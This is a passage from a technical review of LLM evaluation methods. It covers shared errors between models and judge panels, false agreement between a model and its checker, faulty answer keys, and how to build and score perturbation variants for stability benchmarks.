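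Shared errors distort scores when one model, the judge, supplies the answer key for grading another. The graded model then gets credit for wrong answers that match the judge's and loses credit for right answers to questions the judge got wrong. In HELM's data, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges marked free-text answers without a reference. Nine judges each marked answers from a set of 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The score a judge gave a model correlated at 0.84 on average with the CAPA similarity between the two. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble a capable judge more closely. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B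 accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

### Shared difficulty

Neither study allowed for some questions being harder than others, and difficulty alone can make errors overlap. Suppose that two models take a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each model has a 95% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 45% chance for a hard one, and their results on any given question are independent. Both models are 70% accurate overall, so we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 58% of the questions. They actually match on 70.5%, which gives an error consistency of 0.30 even though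 they share no misconceptions.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with difficulty included. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which models the chance that model $j$ gets item $i$ right as

$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ sets how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues subtracted these predictions from the actual results and correlated the residuals for each pair of models. The correlations were strongly positive when every item had the same difficulty, but most shrank considerably and some became slightly negative when difficulty was allowed to vary. They treated each answer option as a separate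 item, so the fitted difficulties also captured how tempting each wrong option was.

That result seems to explain away most of the shared error, but a further experiment by Jo and colleagues casts doubt on that explanation. They fitted the same statistical model to OpenAI's models alone, which probably share much of their design and training, and the remaining correlations looked like noise. As they added models from other companies, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared. This happens because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own results, so if every model in the set has the same misconception, the question looks hard. Jo and colleagues also proved that for any pattern of shared errors, some sufficiently detailed description of the items makes the models look independent. The analysis therefore needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models under test.

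The available substitutes vary in quality. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) uses the share of other models that answer a question correctly. The study has four models, so this share can take only four values. The paper justifies this measure by the correlation of 0.40 to 0.52 between the models' results across questions, but a shared misconception would produce the same correlation.

Using more models makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this problem. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of MMLU questions from 99 early models and again from 606 newer ones. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.83, and the highest possible given the noise was 0.97. Difficulty is therefore fairly stable across model generations, but a misconception that newer models inherit would be just as stable.

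Asking models to rate a task's difficulty works poorly. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of economics exam tasks on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings identified the hardest tasks but did little to separate the rest. Accuracy was about 67% in each of the two quarters of tasks rated easiest, 59% in the third quarter and 38% in the hardest.

Human disagreement is at least independent of the models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the labeller decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Nine language models from seven companies judged the same items, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority human label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

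To test whether difficulty explained the correlation between judges' errors, Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors among the items within each group. This kept each judge's error rate in each group but removed any overlap beyond what those rates would produce by chance. Across 10,000 shuffles, the correlation averaged 0.060 and never reached the real value. Difficulty, measured this way, accounts for about 15% of the real correlation.

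This proxy probably corrects too little for difficulty. Items that divided people were only somewhat more likely to divide the judges (a rank correlation of 0.30), so a sentence that is clear to people may still be hard for every model. Difficulty also varies within each of the three groups. Estimating difficulty from other models can correct too much, because it can count the models' shared errors as difficulty. A benchmark that reports both corrections gives readers a plausible range.

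When someone relies on one model to catch another's mistakes, shared errors do the same damage whatever their cause, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Replacing the second model may help if the two models share a misconception, but is less likely to help if the question is hard for every model.

### Misleading options and wrong answer keys

Tieman and Markou point out that random choice is a poor baseline for error agreement when some wrong options are more tempting than others. Some of the gap between 0.60 and 1/3 on HELM therefore probably comes from how the questions were written.

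Models may also share a bias toward certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options in a test of 24 models and found that letter preference was the largest pattern in the errors apart from overall skill. This pattern depended almost entirely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Still, rotating the options takes little effort and removes doubt about whether letter preference explains the agreement.

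Wrong answer keys do more harm, because they affect good models most. If 5% of the keys are wrong, two models that answer every question correctly will both be marked wrong on that 5%, and their error agreement will be 1. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so errors in the key make up a larger share of their measured errors. This could partly explain why error agreement rises with accuracy.

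People who have inspected unanimous errors have repeatedly found faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) counted 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models in the study missed, and traced some of the shared wrong answers to flawed questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which a whole panel had agreed on an answer marked wrong. In two, the panel was right and the grader had rejected the format of its answer. The paper counts the other four as real errors that stem from shared conventions. In one of these, all the models gave an energy of 1900 kJ per mole where the answer key had 11.44 kJ per gram, which is the same quantity in different units. Whether that is an error depends on how clearly the question asked for a value per gram.

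Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much a faulty answer key contributes. They tested 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that can't be looked up. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of +2. The direction of the errors helps to separate difficulty from other causes, because a question that is merely hard should scatter the estimates both ways. The models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. The correlation between two models' average errors was between 0.60 and 0.69, after allowing for a general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

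To audit the answer key, the researchers flagged questions on which the models largely agreed with each other (the middle half of their estimates spanned no more than a factor of 10) but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. They flagged 29 questions, or 5.5%. They could check four of these independently, and the models were right each time. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the typical shared error by 5.3%, from 1.41 to 1.34 powers of ten, so wrong keys were not the main cause of that error.

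The audit misses a wrong answer in the key when the models' estimates are scattered or the keyed answer is off by less than a factor of 30. It also flags correct answers when the models share a large misconception, so someone has to check each flagged answer to tell the two cases apart. The models were weak, coming within a factor of about 3 of the answer on only 12% to 34% of the questions. For a model that is nearly always right, faults in the key could make up most of the apparent errors.

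On forecasting questions, models' errors can also correlate when the answer key is correct and the models share no faults, because the same outcome enters each model's error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, where the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). If half the events happened and two forecasters guessed probabilities independently and at random, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. The reported correlations therefore don't show whether the models share any faults.

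### The effective number of votes

A team that uses several models as a panel wants to know how many independent opinions it is getting. Suppose that $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\phi$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\bar\phi\right]$$

For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

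$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

For Kohli's nine judges, whose mean correlation $\bar\phi$ is 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. Changing the wording, the label order or the temperature made almost no difference, but asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

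The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Finding the best judge requires a set of labelled items. Kohli simulated judges who had the same error rates as the real ones in each difficulty group but voted independently. That panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Shared difficulty explained 6.8% of the 22-point shortfall with three difficulty groups and 13.5% with ten.

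A low effective number of votes doesn't by itself show that the judges reason alike. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, the judges' results were independent on each question, yet their correlation across the whole test was 0.30. Nine such judges would have only 2.7 effective votes. On two-option questions, their majority vote would be right on almost all of the easy half and 38% of the hard half, or 69% overall, which is slightly worse than a single judge. The shuffling test distinguishes Kohli's panel from this example, but it is only as good as human disagreement is as a measure of difficulty.

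People did better in the same calculation, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes depending on the dataset. Kohli did not have records linking individual annotators' labels across items, so these figures come from simulated panels of ten, with each label drawn at random from each item's 100 human labels. For panels of nine, the range would be about 3.9 to 5.5. The comparison also favours people because the answer key is their own majority label, so the data can show errors made by most models but not those made by most people.

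The tasks also limit the result. At least 80% of people agreed on the label for only 179 of the 1,000 items, so the "correct" answer to many of the rest is a matter of opinion. The effective number was still only 2.67 on those 179 items, and 1.99 on a separate test in which the judges chose the better of two responses. All of these tasks ask for a choice from two or three labels, and judges might overlap less when they mark essays or review code. The panel, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also older than today's leading models.

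### False agreement

With only two models, we can calculate directly how many errors will slip past both. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple case in which two models separately judge the same claims to be true or false. False agreement occurs when both accept a claim that is false. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let $FA$ be the share that both accept. The covariance between the two models' errors is $FA - p_1p_2$, and the correlation $\rho$ is that covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. Rearranging gives

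$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this false agreement to 2.5%, so about half of the better model's errors would go unnoticed. The maximum is 5%, when the weaker model repeats every error of the better one.

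The formula also shows why a checker whose errors are less correlated with the first model's isn't always better: it may accept more false claims. If we replace the second model with one whose error correlation with the first is only 0.2, but which accepts 10% of false claims instead of 5%, false agreement rises from 2.5% to 2.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement for 15 open models on five datasets. They compared the models' yes-or-no answers with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. After they adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, the answers showed false agreement on 13.3% of false claims and the probes on 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from better accuracy. The false agreement expected from independent errors, $p_1p_2$, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%,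 while the part due to correlation changed little, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, but in everyday use nobody has labeled them. Gorbett and colleagues get around this by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error, even if we don't know which claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because false agreement can't be lower.

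Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%.

In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent and would be correct if the facts were reversed, so no calculation from the answers alone can detect these errors. The floor also misses cases in which one model accepts both claims and the other accepts only the false one.

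How much the floor detects depends a lot on the models. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, it detected between 30% and 78% of false agreement in the answers, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 77% for the probes. A model trained to give consistent answers to opposite claims would have a floor close to zero however many errors it shared with another model. A low floor therefore doesn't rule out a problem, though a high one proves there is one. The method also needs true opposites, since a model that accepts two compatible claims may be right about both.

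### Pairing models from different families

A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different company or model family. It reduces the correlation between errors a little:

| Study | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Correlation of errors | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Correlation of average errors | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | Correlation of errors | 0.36 | 0.26 |
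| | False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | Correlation of errors | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| | False agreement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The two kinds of probe differ only in how the researchers fitted them, yet false agreement fell slightly with one and rose slightly with the other. Part of this difference came from two families with only one model each, whose models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without those models, false agreement with the logistic probes was 8.4% for both types of pair, and the mass-mean figures stayed at 9.8% and 8.9%.

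Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs, so its first column is based on very little data. Its three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These differences are small compared with the variation between individual pairs, whose false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% in Gorbett and colleagues' data. Someone choosing a checker will learn more from testing the candidate pair on a few hundred labelled items than from knowing which companies made the models.

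When models' answers are combined, accuracy often matters more than variety. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined estimates from five similarly accurate models, and the error was 6.6% lower than the average error when they combined repeated answers from only one of the five. But the mixture was no better than repeated answers from its best member. None of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than repeated answers from the single most accurate model.

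### Whether agreement predicts a correct answer

A single model's answers can also agree across repeated runs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. The questions came from a difficult part of GPQA and from AIME, a mathematics competition. For each question, Ding measured the share of 50 runs that gave the most common answer and checked whether that answer was right. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but was only 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

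Repeated runs of one model add little evidence because they all share the model's error on that question. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, thirty estimates from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%. When the models saw each other's estimates and revised their own, the spread between them shrank by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed. Agreement reached through discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement between models that answered separately.

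Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 questions, and 6 to 10 of those shared answers were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about 5 expected from their general preferences for certain letters. The corresponding result for Claude Opus 4.7 (6 of 12) was not statistically significant. Tempting options and errors in the answer key could account for some of these matches. All four models chose D on one question where the key listed B, and Ding suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or mislabelled.

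Kohli's panel gives a more favourable picture of agreement between models. When all nine judges gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. Unanimity was clearly informative, but all nine judges were wrong on 29 of the 319 items they agreed on, which would almost never happen if they were independent.

Ding's percentages come from older models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and answered only about half of these GPQA questions correctly, so a more accurate model would make far fewer confident errors. The participants also wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version. Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with a recorded version. The largest model again agreed with itself more often than the middle one (89% against 82%) and was no more accurate, but the sample was too small to confirm that its agreement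 was a worse guide to correctness.

### Choosing models by how they write

If company names are a poor guide to shared errors, the text that models produce may be a better one. Tieman and Markou took their 38 models' responses to open-ended requests (50 responses to each of 100 requests) and measured how well two models' responses compressed together. Suppose that two responses compress to $s$ and $l$ bytes separately, where $s$ is the smaller number, and to $j$ bytes when they are joined first. The distance between them is

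$$d = \frac{j - s}{l}$$

If each response compresses to 1,000 bytes alone and the pair compresses to 1,600 bytes together, the distance is 0.6. If the responses were almost identical, the pair would compress to little more than 1,000 bytes and the distance would be near 0. Length and the mix of characters also affect the distance, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the bytes of each response in random order and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions could predict. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their text.

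With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, pairs that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks in the study. The average correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). This correlation is weak, and it shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better embedding models as the control for meaning. It also depends on the correction, since the unadjusted compression distance had a slight positive correlation with shared wrong answers.

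Even so, the measure helped somewhat in choosing a panel. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and took the 200 most varied. Under a majority vote, these panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of equal accuracy, and slightly more right answers (72.4 against 71.6). Choosing them required no labelled questions, only the models' responses to unrelated requests. The advantage disappeared under a stricter rule that required four of the five answers to match. The varied panels then left more questions unanswered and were no more accurate on those they answered.

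## Writing input changes that should not change the answer

To measure perturbation stability, a benchmark needs several versions of each item that all have the same correct answer. The main danger is a change that alters the question without anyone noticing, because a model that correctly answers the altered question will look unstable. Take this item: "A train ticket costs €12. Maya buys 3 tickets and pays with a €50 note. How much change does she get?" The answer is €14. The common kinds of change would apply to it like this:

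| Change | Example | What it tests | How it can alter the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Maya pays for three €12 train tickets with a €50 note. How much money does she get back?" | Whether the result depends on the wording | A condition becomes vague ("Maya buys three tickets for €12") |
| Typing errors | "Maya buys 3 tikcets and pasy with a €50 note" | Tolerance of careless typing | The error produces another word or number ("€60") |
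| Formatting | The facts appear as a bulleted list | Whether the result depends on layout | Spacing and capitals carry meaning in code and formulas |
| Option order | "€14" moves from option B to option D | Preference for certain letters or positions | "Both A and B" no longer refers to the right options |
| Irrelevant context | "The journey takes 40 minutes" | Ability to ignore unneeded facts | The addition matters after all ("One ticket is for a child") |
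| Changed names | "Maya" becomes "Tomasz" | Whether the result depends on incidental details | The pronouns no longer fit, or the name itself carried information |
| Changed numbers | "€12" becomes "€13" | Whether the model works out the answer or repeats a memorised one | The correct answer is now €11, and the arithmetic may be harder |

Unlike the other changes, changing a number also changes the correct answer. Someone has to compute the new answer and check that the problem still makes sense. At €17 a ticket, Maya can't pay with a €50 note. At €11.85 she can, but the arithmetic is harder, so a wrong answer might reflect weak arithmetic rather than a memorised solution.

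Writing the same number in another form is safer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 336 pairs of school-level problems with changes such as "60%" to "60 percent", and another 341 pairs in which the characters have new names. Units need more care. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) note in *The Wording Effect* that "half an hour" can replace "30 minutes" but "72 hours" can't replace "8 days". When they substitute a name, they change every mention of it, since a later sentence may refer back to it.

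A benchmark can change the question itself or only the instructions around it. In SCORE, Nalbandyan and colleagues kept the questions the same and used ten prompts that differ in wording, where they place the question, and whether they ask for step-by-step reasoning. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers also reordered the options so that the correct answer was A for every question, then B for every question, and so on. Depending on the order of the options, Llama-3.1 405B could appear 1 point more accurate than the 70B version on MMLU-Pro (70.5% against 69.5%) or 12 points more accurate (75% against 63%).

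SCORE also shows how easily a paraphrase can change the task. Nalbandyan and colleagues dropped one prompt that told models to reply "with only a single letter". That instruction probably lowered accuracy by discouraging models from working through the problem before answering. The other nine prompts mix requests for step-by-step reasoning with requests for a plain answer, so some of the remaining variation may come from how much the models reasoned rather than the wording.

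### Building and checking the variants

Benchmark builders should generate the variants, have independent judges compare each one with the original, discard those that fail, and fix the set before testing any model. Removing variants after seeing the results can make a model look more or less stable than it is. Every model should also get the same variants, because otherwise a difference between two models may only reflect the different questions they received.

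Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, followed most of these rules. Their benchmark asks models which of two things to deal with first, such as a healthy dog standing in shallow water or an e-book reader that has fallen into it. Models often chose the dog, although the reader was in more danger. To find out whether this depended on the wording, the researchers took these steps:

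1. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts once, without answering it. Its instructions required it to keep the setting, physical conditions, numbers and times, and to leave the two possible actions in their original order. It could not add new dangers or moral rules.
2. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash compared each rewrite with the original, without seeing each other's verdicts. They judged separately whether it had the same meaning, kept the constraints of the task, was natural English and really changed the wording.
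3. The researchers dropped a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any of these points. They didn't repair rejected rewrites or use the tested models' answers to select them.
4. They read 50 rewrites themselves and found no changes of meaning.
5. They ran four models four times on each of the 262 remaining rewrites, and compared the results with those for the same 262 originals.

Requiring a real change in wording keeps near-copies from passing the check and making every model look stable. None of the four models shifted by a statistically significant amount, but the interval for Jev 1.13 ran from −22 to +10 percentage points.

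Three details could be better. GLM 5.3 Flash was both a judge and one of the tested models. A single model labelled the free-text answers to the rewrites, while a different group of models had labelled the answers to the originals, so a difference between graders could be mistaken for an effect of wording. A check of 50 rewrites found no errors, but if those 50 were a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 15 of the 262.

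Small error rates matter more when each item has many variants. Thakur and colleagues kept about 20 variants per problem on average. If 3% of accepted variants were faulty and the faults were randomly distributed, 46% of problems would have at least one faulty variant (1 − 0.97²⁰). If a benchmark counted a problem as unstable when any variant failed, much of the instability it reported would then come from faulty variants.

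They asked a language model whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer from the variant alone. This is better than asking whether two texts "mean the same", because it catches missing information. But nobody compared the model's judgments with people's, and at least one kind of change may not have preserved the answer. Turning a problem into a series of smaller questions broke 48.9% of previously correct answers, more than any other change. The paper's shortened example contains only questions, with none of the measurements needed to answer them. Phi-4, one of the tested models, replied that it had insufficient information, which was correct if the full version also lacked the measurements.

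Thakur and colleagues found that models largely agree on which kinds of change do the most damage, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that the fragility comes from the rephrasing, not the model. Faulty rephrasings would produce the same pattern, so people should read the variants on which nearly every model fails. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report that in an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, a benchmark for model graders, one reworded instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every model look less stable than it was.

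Programs can catch some faults with little effort. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used a program to check that the changed inputs kept the important numbers. Language models then judged whether paraphrases kept the meaning and whether added context was irrelevant. Formatting changes left every word in place, so their meaning didn't need to be checked. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed and about a fifth failed.

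### Changes that should change the answer

A model that answers B to every question is perfectly stable under paraphrase. Stability is therefore meaningful only if the model also changes its answer when the question really changes. In the earlier version of *JudgeSense*, the better of two candidates always came first, so a model that always chose the first looked both perfectly accurate and perfectly stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues now present each pair in both orders, so such a model scores 50%.

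The remedy is to pair harmless changes with changes that alter the correct answer. In the train-ticket problem, changing "Maya buys 3 tickets" to "Maya buys 3 tickets, one of them free" would raise the correct answer from €14 to €26. A model that handles both kinds of change gives €14 for the paraphrase and €26 for the altered problem.

The idea comes from two 2020 papers. CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, introduced behavioural tests that use both edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it. Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical test items that show whether a model changes its answer where it should.

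For formal problems, software can supply the answers to edited versions. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) describes a method in which the logical form of a problem is edited, a solver checks the edit, and a language model turns the edited form back into ordinary text. Some edits keep the answer and others change it, and the benchmark stores the answer to each edited problem. Comparing a model's results on the two kinds of edit helps show whether it is repeating a familiar answer.

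Li and colleagues altered their scenes by hand. In one original scene, a cat jumps from a table towards a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. In the reversed version, the cat falls from a high balcony and the cup falls into a padded box. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the object in 93% of its responses to the main prompts, but chose the living creature in all of its responses to the ten reversed prompts. Its choices therefore depended on the risks described.

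The reversed scenes are much less informative about Jev 1.13, which chose the living creature in 79% of the main responses and all of the reversed ones. A model that always chose the living creature would also get every reversed scene right. An edit that changes the correct answer is useful only if the suspected shortcut would then give the wrong answer.

Another option is to make the question impossible to answer and check whether the model says so. In Golsefid's benchmark, four models scored between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1 for recognising that essential information was missing. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, three of them scored only 0.07 or 0.08, usually because they calculated a number anyway. A test with only harmless changes would not have revealed this failure.

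*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) extended paired testing to agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps and may use tools. It compared an agent's final answer and intermediate steps before and after a change to the question. All five kinds of change keep the correct answer the same, so *AgentDiff* covers only the half of the CheckList idea that concerns harmless edits.

Paraphrases and synonyms changed agents' answers about 20 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or adding irrelevant sentences did. This held in 64 of 68 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design. But a small language model wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and another small model from the same family checked them, while fixed rules produced the other changes. Bad rewrites may therefore explain part of the gap. Zhang and Guo expected a clear gap in four settings on a new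 model, but it averaged only 1.1 points. When a second model re-judged a sample of the decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations.

*Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026), a benchmark for robots, comes closer to contrast sets. It paraphrases each instruction and also creates versions that change exactly one part, such as the action, the object or the target. For one group of tasks, 34 changed instructions passed the checks. But a robot that fails to reach the new goal may have misunderstood the instruction or may be unable to carry it out. A benchmark for agents therefore needs evidence that the agent can complete the altered task when the instruction is clear.

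### Whether the model or the grader changes

Early studies found that trivial changes to a prompt could have large effects. Sclar and colleagues (2024), in their work on FormatSpread, varied only details such as separators, capitals and spacing, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrased instructions with 20 models on 39 tasks and found that the choice of paraphrase could change which model performed best. Sadrieh (2026) reviews both studies in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*.

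Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this variation comes from the way researchers score answers. One common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and takes the highest, so the model never writes an answer. Another method searches the model's reply for an answer in a fixed format. A change of prompt can lead the model to express the same answer differently, and either method may then mark it wrong.

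Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across these versions when the researchers scored its answers by option probabilities. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when another language model read the written answers and compared them with the key. On the MATH benchmark, rule-based software that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave about the same stability as a model grader.

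Hua and colleagues' study does not show that models are insensitive to wording in general. They changed the instructions, the answer format and the way of requesting a response, but not the questions. They also looked mainly at average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. In one check, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, 88% of questions got the same mark every time. On GPQA, only 52% did, so nearly half changed between right and wrong even with human marking. The GPQA answers came from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and stronger models might well be more consistent.

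Sadrieh's results help explain how averages can hide these changes. In tests of four models, an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples. A single wording was rarely best or worst for every example, so its gains on some examples partly cancelled out its losses on others.

Thakur and colleagues rewrote the questions themselves, used a model grader, and still found large effects. Even changes in spacing made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, so rigid matching can't be the whole explanation. The size of the effect depended on which models did the checking and grading. With one pair of models, 45.9% of problems went from right to wrong on at least one variant, compared with 36.2% when a single different model did both jobs. They tested eight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, so the results don't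 show how today's leading models would behave.

Model graders make errors of their own. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 of them the same material with differently worded grading instructions. Beyond the disagreement from repeating identical instructions, rewording reduced a grader's agreement with itself by an average of about 6 percentage points on factual statements and 18 points on 1-to-5 ratings of a summary's coherence. These graders had no reference answer, which should make their task harder than comparing a response with an answer key. A benchmark that keeps its grading instructions fixed also avoids this source of variation within its own results, but not in comparisons with another team's results.

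Even a good grader can distort a measure of flips, which are changes from right to wrong or the reverse. If a grader makes random errors on 1% of answers, comparing two answers to the same question will produce a false flip about 2% of the time. If the model really flips on 2% of questions, about half of the apparent flips will be grading errors. Hua and colleagues found that their grader's marks closely matched people's, while Thakur and colleagues made no such comparison. The most efficient check is to have people regrade the answers wherever a flip appears, plus a smaller sample of the rest to catch flips that the grader missed.

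### How large a change is

Some benchmarks arrange changes from mild to severe so that researchers can see when a model starts to fail. This requires a measure of severity. Golsefid uses the share of the text that changed:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of the original and changed texts. The measure is easy to reproduce, but it has little to do with difficulty. Changing "3 tickets" to "4 tickets" in the train-ticket problem gives a score of 0.01, although the answer changes. Swapping two equal halves of a text gives a score of about 0.5, although every word is still there.

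Golsefid checks the meaning separately, so a problem whose meaning has changed can't pass just because its score is low. But changes with equal scores aren't equally challenging for models. Golsefid recorded the mildest level at which each model's accuracy fell below 80% of its original value. No model fell below that threshold under paraphrasing or reformatting, even at the most severe level, but GPT-4o-mini did at the mildest level of irrelevant context. The five levels also use different score ranges for different kinds of change, so level 3 paraphrasing and level 3 reformatting may not involve the same amount of editing.

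Combining all the kinds of change into one curve makes the levels even harder to interpret. In Golsefid's results, overall accuracy falls sharply at level 5, mainly because that level includes the problems with impossible premises, which are hard for a reason unrelated to how many characters changed.

When Zhang and Guo compared changes of similar size, the gap of about 20 points between their two groups remained. It was almost the same whether they measured size by characters, words, similarity of meaning or length, so these measures did not explain the gap. Thakur and colleagues found that failure was somewhat related to changes in length. Rewrites of about the same length broke 19.6% of correct answers, shorter ones 28.9%, and those more than twice as long 34.7%. The kind of change mattered more, with rates from 11.7% to 48.9%.

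A benchmark can still use edit distance to describe how much text changed if it calls the measure edit size and reports each kind of change separately. None of these three studies collected the separate evidence needed to claim that one change is harder than another, such as how often each change misleads people or slows them down.

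## Scoring stability and separating it from random variation

A model's average accuracy can stay the same while its results on individual items change considerably, because gains on some items cancel losses on others. Suppose someone puts an irrelevant paragraph before each of 100 test items. The model's chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on five items, falls from 0.8 to 0.2 on another five, and stays at 0.9 on the remaining 90. Its expected accuracy is 86% with or without the paragraph, but anyone who relies on it for the five items that got worse will now usually get a wrong answer.

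### Five stability scores

The flip rate is the share of items on which the mark differs between the original and the changed version. Some researchers instead count every change of answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another, so a report should state which definition it uses. When an item has several paraphrases, *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) uses both the share of paraphrases that change the model's answer and a flag for whether any of them does. The flag is harder to compare between benchmarks because more paraphrases mean more chances to set it off.

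All-variants-correct accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right on every version. The best-to-worst spread is the model's highest accuracy on any single version minus its lowest.

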